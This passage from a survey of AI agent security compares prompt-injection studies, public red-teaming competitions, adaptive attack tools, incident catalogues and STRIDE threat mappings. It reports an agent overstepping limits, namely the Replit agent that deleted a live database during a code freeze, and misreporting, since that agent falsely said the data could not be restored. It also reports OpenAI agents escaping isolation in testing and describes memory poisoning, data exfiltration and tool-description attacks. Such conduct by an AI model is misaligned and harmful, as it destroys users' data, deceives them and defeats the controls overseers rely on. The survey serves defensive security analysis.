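so the second step cost the attacker almost nothing. Zhan and colleagues think agents balked more at direct harm because it is more obviously damaging. Looking up someone's medical records on their behalf is a normal thing for an assistant to do.

Attack success was, however, more closely associated with the user's request than with the attacker's goal. Zhan and colleagues measured both associations on a scale from 0 to 1. For direct harm, the association was 0.28 with the request and 0.18 with the goal. For theft, it was 0.31 and 0.20. A different set of 17 requests might therefore have changed the results considerably.

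The two categories also overlap. Eleven of the 30 direct-harm goals concern data security. One of them is to move private files to a temporary folder, which someone else could plausibly classify as a threat to confidentiality.

### Objectives and difficulty in RedTeamCUA

Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025) found the opposite order in *RedTeamCUA*. They tested agents that operate a computer through screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard, and sorted 24 attacker goals by the three traditional security objectives. The confidentiality goals were to send the user's local files out through a chat, a shared folder or a public forum. The integrity goals were to damage data, for instance by deleting a file, and the availability goals included stopping a service and filling the disk. Combining the 24 goals with nine legitimate tasks and four variations in wording gave 864 cases.

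The attacker could write only where an ordinary user could, such as in a forum comment or a chat message, and could not see the user's request. But Liao and colleagues favoured the attacker by matching each injection to the kind of task the user had set. They started each test with the agent already looking at the injection and ran each test three times. An attack counted as successful if a script found the damage after any of the three runs. A language model also judged whether the agent had attempted the attacker's goal, even if it failed.

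The next table gives the success rate, then the attempt rate, for injections in chat messages. Operator is an OpenAI agent that asks for confirmation before critical actions and pauses when it detects an injection. The version without checks simulates a user who approves everything.

| Agent | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% / 100% | 95% / 98% | 58% / 100% |
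| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer-use version | 27% / 82% | 60% / 73% | 44% / 69% |
| Operator without checks | 22% / 73% | 49% / 60% | 38% / 65% |
| Operator | 3% / 8% | 7% / 13% | 6% / 19% |

Integrity looks like the weak point by success rate, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the unchecked Operator were most easily led into attempting confidentiality attacks. They weren't good enough at carrying them out. No confidentiality attack through the shared folder or the forum succeeded against any of the seven agents tested, although the agents attempted between 8% and 88% of them. Liao and colleagues explain that deleting a file is simple, while stealing one requires finding it, extracting its contents and sending them out through another application.

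This also explains much of the conflict with InjecAgent's results. In InjecAgent, an agent could send stolen data with one call to an email tool, while an agent that has to navigate a chat program with a mouse has many more chances to fail. Requiring several actions makes theft less likely to succeed only while those actions are hard for the agent, and agents have become much better at using computers.

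Liao and colleagues later tested newer models on 50 of the most successful attacks, this time requiring the agents to navigate to the injection themselves. Claude Opus 4.5 carried out 38 of the 46 attacks with a valid result (83%). It failed to reach the right page only twice, compared with 15 times out of 50 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4.6 detected the injection in 25 of 50 cases and carried out the attack in the other 25. Liao and colleagues did not split these results by security objective, but the selection probably contains few confidentiality goals because they chose the 50 attacks for their earlier success.

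### Public competitions

In competitions, people trying to win a prize devise the attacks instead of the researchers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their policies. The agents used 22 models from that time, including GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in 44 simulated settings. Automated judges scored the attempts, and participants could appeal to human experts. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded.

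Two of the four categories of goal were confidentiality breaches and prohibited actions. In one confidentiality case, a user got a medical assistant to reveal another patient's records. The success rates were:

| Goal | Direct injection | Indirect injection | All attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality breach | 7.8% | 29.8% | 17.1% |
| Prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% | 15.9% |

The last column combines direct and indirect injection, which rank the two categories in opposite orders. Attacks on confidentiality have a slightly higher success rate in that column, partly because of how many direct and indirect attempts each category received. Indirect injection is the relevant case for Ana's assistant, because she is not the attacker, and in that case prohibited actions succeeded more often.

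The organiser, Gray Swan, ran another competition on indirect injection alone. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 272,000 attempts by 464 participants against 13 models. The attacker controlled one piece of outside text, saw the conversation up to that point and knew which action to trigger. An attack normally succeeded only if the agent took the action and hid this from the user in its final reply.

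Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are far below the 27.1% average for indirect injection in the 2025 competition, but part of the difference comes from the scoring. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but roughly half of those attempts failed the extra test on the reply. Dziemian and colleagues grouped the results by agent type instead of by objective. Tool-calling agents were the most vulnerable (4.8%), followed by computer-use agents (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%). Gray Swan has held several more rounds since, most recently in August 2026.

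*Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a ten-day contest with 217 active players and 11 challenges. The success rate was about 82.5% for challenges about manipulating a model's output and 74.6% for those about extracting data. These rates are so high because a challenge counts as solved however many attempts failed first, which can make them hard to compare with results from the experiments above.

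### Results for newer models

A few experiments from 2026 compare theft with other goals on more recent models. *Bad Memory* (2026) tested attacks through the memory files of coding agents. The attacks never obtained credentials from the stronger models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus, but attacks aimed at unauthorised tool use succeeded at a high rate on almost every model. Newer models may therefore protect secrets better than they resist unauthorised tool use, but the difference could also come from the memory files, which were different for each goal. Each figure also rests on only ten trials, and an attack that works a quarter of the time would fail all ten in about 6% of such tests.

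*Hidden in Memory* (2026) has much larger samples. With GPT-5.4, attacks meant to steal data or violate privacy succeeded in 26.1% of 675 trials, compared with 42.7% for attacks that promoted a commercial interest. Theft and privacy attacks succeeded in 19.7% of trials with GPT-5.5, 8.7% with Gemini 3.1 and 0.1% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. These figures appear to count memories that the attacker planted, which happens before any data leaks.

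Models also differ in which attack goals they will carry out. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) tested nine goals, including credential theft and financial fraud, on live services, where a successful attack actually moved money or forwarded mail. The two most capable models carried out seven to nine of the goals. The Qwen models carried out almost only one, bypassing access controls in Slack, and refused most of the others.

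Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes a small comparison using Beam, a new open-weight model. Gray Swan gave Beam tasks that it could complete honestly or by crossing a stated line. Beam leaked no credentials in two situations with five runs each. When it could finish only by overwriting a package registry that other people relied on, it did so in three of five runs. Beam's designers might therefore worry more about its actions than about leaks, but five runs per situation are too few to support a general ranking.

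Developers' headline figures are less useful for sorting attacks by objective. Reflection compared 11 open-weight models, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, under a fixed injection attack, but combined all the attacker's goals into one rate per test. The low figures for Claude Opus 5 mentioned earlier are also totals, so they don't show whether the attacks that still succeeded were thefts or harmful actions.

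### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Most of these experiments used a fixed attack text, but a real attacker can revise the text after a failure. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IterInject*, measured the difference by rerunning 248 InjecAgent cases on four models from 2026. They used the benchmark's original text and two programs that revise an attack after each failure, the earlier AgentVigil and their own IterInject. Each cell below gives the success rate for direct harm, then for completed data theft.

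| Model | Original text | AgentVigil | IterInject |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 0% / 0% | 14.2% / 21.9% | 44.2% / 22.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.7% / 2.3% | 28.3% / 60.2% | 45.0% / 44.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.7% / 4.7% | 89.2% / 93.8% | 90.8% / 89.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0% / 7.0% | 48.3% / 58.6% | 69.2% / 60.2% |

All four models look nearly safe against the original text, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed about nine times in ten against the adaptive attacks. Which objective looks weaker also depends partly on the attacker's software, even with the same models and goals. On every model, theft was easier than direct harm with AgentVigil, while direct harm was easier than theft with IterInject, though by less than a percentage point on two of them.

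One reason adaptive attacks do so much better is that developers can train a model to recognise a known text or filter it out, as Zhan and colleagues warned about their own benchmark. This protects against that text and perhaps little else. Dziemian and colleagues point out that adaptive attacks have easily beaten defences with a reported attack success rate of zero.

The other reason is repetition. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

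1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

At *p* = 0.5%, the rate for Claude Opus 4.5 in the 2026 competition, an attacker making 200 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, because some scenarios are much harder than others. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts in 37 scenarios. If these had been spread evenly and each had the same chance of success, attackers would have succeeded in around 30 scenarios, but they succeeded in only 13. Even so, the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded (35%) is a better guide to what a persistent attacker could do than the share of attempts that succeeded (0.5%).

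In Reflection's tests of Beam, a fixed attack succeeded in 3.1% of 949 episodes on one benchmark and 3.6% of 560 on another. A short instruction to ignore commands in tool outputs reduced these rates to 0.3% and zero, but Reflection says the results don't measure robustness to attackers who adapt. Gray Swan then ran an automated attacker against Beam that could make up to 200 attempts per scenario. Individual attempts rarely worked, but repeated attempts could still find a successful attack in most scenarios.

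Adapting an attack helps much less when the defence does not depend on the model recognising the attack. Chen and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash with a tool filter, which keeps untrusted content from influencing the agent's choice of tools. Each of the three kinds of attack succeeded in 0.4% of AgentDojo cases, compared with 33% to 48% without a defence. FIDES and CaMeL rely on the same principle.

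### Success rates and risk

What counts as a successful attack also varies between experiments. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran 56 attacks, including 11 thefts and 13 unauthorised changes to data, against 19 models. They scored every run twice. A language model judged whether the injection had influenced the agent's actions or decisions, and automatic checks looked for evidence such as a stolen file. The judge counted fewer successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 than on Claude Haiku 4.5 (3.2% against 8.4%), but the automatic checks counted more (11.4% against 8.6%). Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading Sonnet's low score as robustness, because many of its runs stopped early when they reached a spending limit.

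Whether an attack works also depends on the software around the model. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated 456 successful attacks in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, only 22.4% still worked. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey, recommends that any security claim be reported with the versions of the model and the surrounding software, the agent's permissions, the exact trust boundary, and the number of legitimate tasks the agent completed. The number of completed tasks matters because an agent that does nothing is also hard to hijack.

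Researchers can disagree about whether an outcome is an attack. In *MetaPI*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) base the answer on who wrote the text and what that person may decide. They count it as ordinary data manipulation when a supplier's own invoice raises the amount due, because suppliers set their prices, but as an injection when an unrelated email gets the agent to pay the higher amount. They sort attacks by whether they redirect an action the user wanted or add a new one. Stealing a password counts as an added action, so a high rate for "added actions" on their benchmark could consist largely of confidentiality breaches.

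Suppose all of this were settled and the success rates were exact. A higher rate would still not mean a greater risk. For a set of attacker goals *g*, the expected loss is roughly

*L* = Σ *a*(*g*) × *p*(*g*) × *h*(*g*),

where *a* is how often attackers try for a goal, *p* is how often they succeed and *h* is the harm when they do. The experiments measure only *p*. Researchers choose *a* themselves when they decide how many cases to write for each goal, and participants in a competition choose it according to the prizes.

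In the chat results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, integrity attacks succeeded 60% of the time and confidentiality attacks 27%. If attackers tried both equally often, confidentiality would still be the larger risk whenever a leak did more than about 2.3 times as much harm as damaged data. For Ana, a stolen tax return is at least that much worse than a deleted file with a backup. For a company whose agent maintains the only copy of its production records, damaged data could be worse than a leak. Designers have to estimate the harm for their own system, as federal agencies do with their impact ratings, before they can use success rates to decide what to protect first.

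## Incidents and surveys from deployed agents

Incidents involving agents in ordinary use can show what attack experiments leave out, such as actual losses and failures that no attacker caused. But many published "real-world attacks" are demonstrations by researchers in which nobody lost anything, so the details of each case matter.

### Eleven attacks on working products

To support their view that the model is an untrusted component, the researchers behind *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyse eleven attacks on agents and similar tools. For each attack, they list which of five established security principles the product violated:

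- *Least privilege* gives each component only the permissions that its task needs.
- *Tamper resistance* prevents attackers from altering the parts of a system that its security depends on.
- *Complete mediation* means that the system checks every request against its policy, with no way around the check.
- *Secure information flow* keeps sensitive information from leaking to untrusted places.
- *Human weak link* means that the design allows for mistakes by users, administrators and developers.

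The researchers found a violation of secure information flow in all eleven attacks, so the table gives only the other principles.

| Attack | What the attacker gained | Other principles violated |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | The user's private data, such as emails | Least privilege, complete mediation |
| Devin, exposed ports | Access to all the agent's files | Least privilege |
| Devin, leaked secrets | Secrets stored in the agent's environment | Least privilege |
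| ChatGPT memory | The user's later conversations | Tamper resistance |
| Amp | The power to run commands on the developer's computer | Tamper resistance |
| DeepSeek | Control of the user's account | Complete mediation |
| Terminal DiLLMa (command-line tools) | Unauthorised actions in the user's terminal, possibly including data theft | Complete mediation |
| ChatGPT Operator | Personal details from a site where the user was logged in | Human weak link |
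| Cursor | Project secrets and cloud credentials | Least privilege |
| Claude Code | Secret keys on the developer's computer | Least privilege |
| AI ClickFix (computer-use agents) | The power to run commands on the computer | Least privilege, human weak link |

Eight of the eleven attacks exposed private data or credentials, and all eleven violated secure information flow. The second result is weaker evidence for protecting confidentiality first than it looks, because the researchers apply the principle more broadly than they define it. They define secure information flow as keeping secrets in, but in some cases the violation they describe is letting untrusted instructions in. Devin's exposed ports count because the agent accepted instructions from an unknown source, and Operator counts because it didn't check where a request came from. The researchers are therefore applying Biba's integrity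 rule as well as Bell and LaPadula's confidentiality rule. Every attack began with untrusted content reaching a model, so all eleven would break the broader principle even if the attackers had only deleted files.

The other entries are also partly matters of judgement. The researchers' written analysis of the Cursor attack adds complete mediation and tamper resistance, which their table omits, and their analysis of the ChatGPT attack adds least privilege.

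The choice of cases probably explains much of the emphasis on theft. Ten of the eleven come from Embrace The Red, security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog. He also co-wrote an earlier version of the paper, *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025). The eleventh case, Cursor, comes from Zenity, a security company. Rehberger has written many times about getting data out of chatbots, and a list drawn mainly from his work reflects what he looks for.

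His account of the ChatGPT memory attack also suggests why a researcher might concentrate on theft. According to Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, he told OpenAI in May 2024 that an untrusted website could plant false memories in ChatGPT. OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security concern. In June he demonstrated that a planted memory could also leak the user's later conversations. OpenAI fixed the leak in September by blocking the route it used, but websites and documents could still plant memories.

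OpenAI treated the problem as a security matter only once Rehberger demonstrated data theft. Other companies may respond differently, but a researcher who wants an integrity failure fixed has good reason to show that it can be used to steal data before reporting it.

### Replit, Cline and other incidents

In July 2025 an agent made by Replit, a platform for building software from plain-language instructions, deleted the live database of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. Fortune (2025) reports that SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, had declared a code freeze, a period when nothing in the live system should change. SaaStr published its own account of the damage. The database held 1,206 records on executives and at least 1,196 on companies.

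Action integrity failed first, when the agent changed code during the freeze despite eleven warnings in capital letters. SaaStr then lost the data, which made an application it was building unavailable. The agent also wrongly replied that nobody could restore the database, which nearly stopped SaaStr from attempting a recovery that eventually succeeded. SaaStr describes no attacker or leak.

The development and live versions of the application had shared one database, so a mistake during development could destroy real records. Within 72 hours, Replit announced that it would separate the development and live databases and keep its agent out of the live one by default. It also promised better tools for restoring earlier versions. Because these measures control actions, they would limit a hijacked agent just as well as one that makes a mistake. SaaStr still doubted that Replit's platform could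 enforce a code freeze.

On 17 February 2026 an attacker published an unauthorised version of the command-line tool for Cline, a coding agent. Anyone who installed it also got OpenClaw, a legitimate program they hadn't asked for. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) reports that this version was available for about eight hours, that it contained no malicious code and that nobody took user data.

The weakness was in an agent Cline had set up in December to sort bug reports. Any GitHub user could file a report, and the agent could run commands while reading it. An attacker could use the agent to reach Cline's credentials for publishing its software. The security researcher Adnan Khan reported this on 1 January, but Cline didn't act until he made it public on 9 February. It removed the agent within half an hour and began replacing the credentials, but deleted the wrong one and left an exposed one active.

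Several security objectives failed in turn. Cline's design let text from strangers steer the agent, which compromised the integrity of the agent's actions. Cline compares this setup to giving every GitHub user the ability to run commands. It put the confidentiality of a credential at risk, and somebody then used the credential to violate the integrity of the software. Classifying the incident only by its final harm would make it purely an integrity failure, although better protection of the credential would also have stopped it.

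The role of AI in the largest recent theft is less clear. On 29 October 2026 attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blames a North Korean group (Greig, 2026: *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). According to Binance's report, summarised in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026), the intrusion began in June with a compromised developer tool. On 20 October the attackers used an engineer's infected computer, "together with an internal AI tool", to take over the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to empty the wallets.

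The AI tool had a documented role in one step of a five-month operation. Unauthorised people used it, which is a failure of action integrity but doesn't show that they used prompt injection. Malware had compromised the engineers' computers well before that step. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal argues that the tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

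Sometimes the agent itself is the source of the threat. In July 2026, with no outside attacker directing them, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolation during internal testing and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

### Databases of incidents

A handful of well-documented cases can't show which failures are common. Larger collections exist, but most don't sort incidents by security objective. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) describes the best-known general collection, the AI Incident Database, which held 1,366 incidents in March 2026. The database's classification schemes cover the type of harm and the technical cause, among other things, and apply to every kind of AI.

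ROGUE-AI, the catalogue in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), comes closest to a count of incidents by security objective. It contains 199 agent incidents from 2025 and the first ten months of 2026. Coding agents account for 67, and developers' own test environments for another 30. In the 72 incidents that happened in the wild, the most common harm was data loss (32), compared with 10 for data disclosure and 10 for breaches of containment. By contrast, most of the eleven attacks exposed data.

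Much of the difference comes from accidents. ROGUE-AI lists 13 incidents without an attacker for 2025 and 77 for January to October 2026. Over the same periods, the number with an attacker grew only from 50 to 59. Some of the increase may simply reflect wider use of agents and more public interest in their failures. The catalogue's causes include these three:

- Unchecked authority (27 incidents) means that an agent took a high-impact action for which a human process would have required a confirmation, a limit or a narrower scope.
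- Goal overreach (27) means that an agent went beyond the scope of its task.
- Wrong target (25) means that an agent acted on the wrong environment, file, recipient or amount.

All three are failures of action integrity, but the harm may be a disclosure. In one example of unchecked authority, coding agents published internal screenshots through employees' accounts. Emailing the wrong person named Mike would be a case of wrong target.

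In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) separate actual harm from demonstrations more carefully. They searched 17 kinds of source, such as security advisories, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates. After merging duplicates, they had 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. Each record has a source and a quotation that establishes what happened. They call harm *realised* only if a real party suffered the consequence. An attack demonstrated on a live product doesn't qualify, even if its discoverers call it a real-world exploit.

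The registry also covers self-driving vehicles and cases where a person acted on an AI system's output. The next table includes only the 336 records where a generative AI system acted.

| How the event became public | Records | Realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt seen in the wild | 56 | 44 |
| Failure without an attacker | 38 | 34 |
| Vulnerability disclosed to or by a vendor | 164 | 2 |
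| Research demonstration | 78 | 1 |

Vulnerability disclosures and demonstrations make up 72% of these records but only three of the 81 cases of realised harm. Of those 81 cases, 34 (42%) had no attacker. The largest source is Embrace The Red, the blog behind ten of the eleven attacks. When Kumar and colleagues removed its records, the table's total fell by 75, but the number of cases with realised harm did not change. The demonstrations show what an attacker could do rather than what users have lost, but they are still useful because a company can fix a flaw before anybody exploits it.

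The mix of sources can also create misleading patterns. Demonstrations and vulnerability disclosures make up 76 of the 83 records about assistants, compared with 26 of the 59 about fully autonomous systems. This difference may help explain why harm occurred in 8% of the assistant records and 54% of those about fully autonomous systems. Kumar and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion about whether autonomy is dangerous. They also warn against using the registry to estimate how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many agents were running without incident.

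Designers use incident reports and surveys to check what experiments leave out. All of InjecAgent's test cases include an attacker, so none could reproduce accidents in which an agent runs a destructive command or publishes something without anyone prompting it to. A designer who relied only on attack success rates would miss those failures.

The registry has weaknesses too. Kumar and colleagues sort records by how the failure happened, not by whether it affected confidentiality, integrity or availability. One person assigned the labels and a second could see them while checking the records, so there is no independent measure of agreement. Kumar and colleagues also acknowledge a conflict of interest, because their employer sells security products for agents.

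Other collections use different inclusion rules. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) analyses 695 incidents from two public repositories, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. The researchers kept an incident only if it involved a real agent, caused an actual failure or harm, and arose between the agent and the people using or encountering it, and they rejected 255 candidates. *The CASE Framework* (2026) accepts a demonstrated attack on a working product if its mechanism is clear, so a demonstration could appear in this collection but not in the first.

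*Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026) examines how people describe losing control of coding agents in public complaints. In three cases a hard limit failed; in one of them, a schedule capped at 17 runs started 116. The evidence for that case is the complainant's own reading of the logs, and a single researcher labelled all the complaints. Such complaints are useful for finding failures that attack researchers don't look for, but they are a poor basis for counting those failures.

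### Reporting bias and surveys

All of these counts depend on what people notice and what they publish. If *n*(*g*) is the number of failures of kind *g*, and *r*(*g*) is the share that becomes public, even a complete database of public incidents would contain only

*N*(*g*) = *n*(*g*) × *r*(*g*).

In ROGUE-AI's figures for incidents in the wild, data loss outnumbers disclosure by 32 to 10. But if a disclosure were less than 31% as likely to become public as a data loss, disclosure would be the more common harm. This is quite possible, because people usually notice a deleted database when something stops working, while copying a file leaves the original in place and can go unnoticed.

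Silent corruption may be the hardest failure to notice. The data is still there and the application still runs, so the owner has to compare the data with a known correct version to find the change. To rule out other tampering, Cline checked every release it had published since December, across four distribution channels, against its source code or release records. Ana has no such record to check her assistant's memory against. If an injected email changed the note about Thursday, she might miss the workshop and assume she had made the mistake herself. Incident databases probably undercount silent corruption more than any other integrity failure.

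Other pressures favour reports of stolen data. In the ChatGPT memory case, a demonstrated theft got a response that a report of tampering did not. The overlap between repositories is also small. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* compared 20 incidents from one repository with 16 from the other, all with "agent" in the title, and found only six in both. This comparison can't detect incidents missing from both repositories. Kumar and colleagues add that people seldom report controls that worked, so a database can't show which safeguards prevented harm.

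Breach laws also affect which incidents are recorded. Kumar and colleagues cite the VERIS Community Database, a public collection of security breaches whose maintainers warn that legal requirements skew its contents. Many of these laws require a company to report the exposure of personal data, and the EU's data protection law also covers its destruction or alteration. But these laws generally don't apply when an agent corrupts a company's stock records or pays the wrong supplier, so a company can often keep such a failure private to avoid embarrassment.

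A survey of randomly chosen organisations could avoid some of these biases, because it would reach companies that had never published an incident. Respondents would need to report what their agents had lost or damaged over a fixed period, and how many agents they ran. In OWASP's vote, practitioners instead rank risks, so the results show which failures worry them. Those worries may depend partly on the demonstrations they have read about. Even a good survey would miss leaks and corruption that respondents hadn't noticed, so its organisers would also have to check a sample of systems for damage.

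## Expert mappings of STRIDE onto agent threats

Incident reports and surveys cover only failures that somebody has noticed, whereas threat modelling should find failures in advance. The Microsoft engineers who chose STRIDE's six categories in 1999 did not have to define tampering for a program that may follow instructions in whatever it reads. Since 2021, several groups of researchers have published mappings that list what each category covers in a system built around a machine learning model. Most of these mappings also pair the threats with controls.

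### How researchers made the mappings

In *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE*, Mauri and Damiani (2022) extended STRIDE-AI, a method they had presented a year earlier. They start from assets, such as training data and trained models, and apply failure mode and effects analysis, a technique from military and aerospace engineering. The analyst lists what each asset is for, asks what defect could stop it from working, and identifies the security property that the failure breaks. Labelled training data, for instance, fails if someone adds false items or changes the labels, so it needs authenticity and integrity. The matching threats are spoofing and tampering. A deployed model needs all six security properties that STRIDE covers.

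Mauri and Damiani also redefined the properties for machine learning. Authorisation, for example, means that only authorised parties can give the model inputs and receive its outputs. The definition predates language model agents and doesn't suit them. Anyone who knows Ana's email address can send input to her assistant's model, so the assistant breaks this rule whenever it opens a stranger's email.

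An unrelated paper with the same name, *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026), does not cite the earlier work. It gives each STRIDE category one equivalent for AI. Tampering becomes the poisoning of data or models, for example, and elevation of privilege becomes "alignment bypass", which means getting a model to ignore its safety training. The researchers tried the method on one sandboxed chatbot that answered questions about a fictional company's products and read customers' emails. Using the mapping, they identified prompt injection through those emails as a likely threat. They ran 50 attack prompts three times each, and the attacks succeeded 80% of the time. The success rate fell to 15% after they stripped formatting from retrieved documents and put markers around the emails.

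The result shows that the defences worked against those prompts. It is weaker evidence of the mapping's value, because an analyst who already knew about prompt injection would have tested for it anyway. The chatbot was also not an agent, and Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz name the reliance on a single case as a main limitation.

In *LLM in the Middle*, Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) searched for papers on the security of language models, found 2,217 references and narrowed them down to 198 that propose attacks or defences. They drew on these papers to model threats to four typical systems, one of which is an agent that assists a user. They gave each threat one or more STRIDE letters, a severity score out of ten and a list of defences. Tampering and information disclosure each apply to nine of the 11 threats they list for the agent, denial of service to seven, spoofing to three, elevation of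 privilege to two and repudiation to one. A single attack can therefore belong to several categories, as Kohnfelder and Garg accepted in 1999.

The most conventional use of STRIDE is in Nagaraja and Bahsi's 2025 study of a medical chatbot, *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System*. They drew a data flow diagram with five external entities, 33 data flows, seven processes and four data stores, and applied STRIDE per element. For lack of space, they published the analysis of only one element of each kind.

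They first had to decide what kind of element a language model is. They drew it as a process, to which all six categories apply, because spoofing and elevation of privilege would not apply to a data store. But they note that they would have drawn a model on a provider's servers as an external entity, with spoofing and repudiation as the main threats. If the designers of Ana's assistant rented their model, they could therefore overlook the other four categories, even though an injected email would be just as dangerous. They would have to identify those threats on the data flows to and from the model.

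Several mappings have a narrower subject:

- *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) takes threats from existing lists and sorts them by STRIDE category for each component of a system that uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools.
- *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) uses STRIDE to audit the source code of the software that runs around the model.
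- *The Aegis Protocol* (2025) and *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) use STRIDE to justify designs for giving agents verifiable identities.

OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) has the fullest list of agent threats, with 17 threats numbered T1 to T17 and mitigations for each. It does not use STRIDE. OWASP considers STRIDE too rooted in traditional vulnerabilities to use on AI without expanding or mapping it, and worries that formal methods put off newcomers. Instead, OWASP asks six questions about the agent: whether it decides its own steps, relies on stored memory, uses tools, depends on authentication, needs human involvement to do its job, and works with other agents. Each "yes" leads to a group of threats. For Ana's assistant, the answer is "yes" to all but the last question.

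### Spoofing

Spoofing violates authentication, the assurance that someone or something is what it claims to be. With agents, the false identity may be that of a user, an agent, a tool or a model. In Moia and colleagues' agent scenario, an attacker can impersonate the agent when it contacts the model, or pose as the server that runs the model. Nagaraja and Bahsi also count fake model updates as spoofing. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz give the example of a service that claims to offer free access to a well-known model and records everything its users type.

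*Who is the 'I' in AI?* describes the Sybil attack, in which one attacker runs many agents, each with a valid, properly registered identity. Checking the agents one at a time finds nothing wrong, because the deception is that they appear to be independent.

OWASP's version of this threat, T9, includes the theft of an agent's own identity. In one scenario, badly configured cloud storage lets an attacker find a long-lived access token, a digital key that a program uses to log in. If this were the token that Ana's assistant uses for her mailbox, the thief could read and send her mail without going through the model. Neither the model's resistance to prompt injection nor any check in the control program would stop the thief.

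Most of the controls concern proof of identity. OWASP recommends identity checks, least privilege and continuous monitoring, possibly with a second model that looks for unusual behaviour. Moia and colleagues recommend encrypting data in transit, authenticating devices and keeping software up to date to counter a false server. In *The Aegis Protocol*, agents have cryptographic identities and sign with their own keys. The paper also lists the risk that remains after each control, which the other mappings rarely do. For this control, the remaining risk is that an attacker who breaches the agent may also get its key.

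### Tampering

Tampering violates integrity, but the mappings differ in how broadly they define it. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz apply it mainly to the poisoning of training data or of the model, which permanently changes the model's behaviour. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* lists an agent that secretly switches to an altered model while running. Both concern model integrity. Moia and colleagues define tampering much more broadly, also including the documents an agent retrieves, the model's inputs and outputs, and the configuration of the surrounding system.

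Memory is the most distinctive target in an agent. OWASP lists memory poisoning first in its taxonomy, as T1. In one of its scenarios, an attacker keeps repeating a false pricing rule to a travel agent until the agent's memory lists chartered flights as free. The attacker then books them without paying. In another, several customer service agents share a memory, so one false refund policy affects them all. An email might similarly plant a false note in the memory of Ana's assistant, saying that the organiser has a new address. A month later, the assistant would send her registration details to the wrong person.

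OWASP suggests checking content before the agent stores it, keeping sessions separate, controlling who can write to memory, and taking snapshots so that someone can restore an earlier version, although snapshots help only if someone notices the false note.

Tool descriptions are a less obvious target. A model chooses which tool to use by reading a short description of each one, so whoever writes the description can influence the choice. OWASP describes an attacker who puts a misleading description in a shared tool registry. Another agent relies on it, calls the tool and leaks sensitive data. OWASP classifies this as abuse of protocols between agents (T16) and recommends validating the information that describes tools. It would also count as tampering under Moia and colleagues' definition, because the description is an input to the model.

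Mauri and Damiani's case study shows how training data can be falsified even when the readings in it are signed. The system they analysed predicts equipment failures at solar power stations. Devices at each station sign their readings, which makes it hard for an attacker to add false ones to the training data. But the company adds the labels later on its own platform, where someone with access could change them, and the devices' signatures would not reveal the change.

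A signature on the workshop invitation would help Ana even less. It could prove that the email arrived exactly as sent, but the sender wrote the injection. Nobody has altered the email, the mailbox or the model, so prompt injection counts as tampering only if the term includes supplying text that makes the model misbehave.

Nagaraja and Bahsi accept that wider meaning. They place prompt injection under tampering at two points in their diagram, the data flow from the user to the web application and the model itself. These points suggest different controls. Engineers can filter incoming text, and data scientists can fine-tune the model to reject improper prompts. The two groups are often separate teams, and Nagaraja and Bahsi warn that each may work without regard to the other. They leave tailored countermeasures to future work.

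*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* also separates tampering with what reaches the prompt from tampering with what the surrounding software executes. The distinction is useful for Ana's assistant because filtering the invitation protects the prompt, while checking a proposed deletion protects execution and can still work after the filter has failed.

### Repudiation

Repudiation violates non-repudiation, the ability to prove afterwards who did something. The user, the developer and the author of a web page may all have contributed to an agent's action, and each can plausibly blame another.

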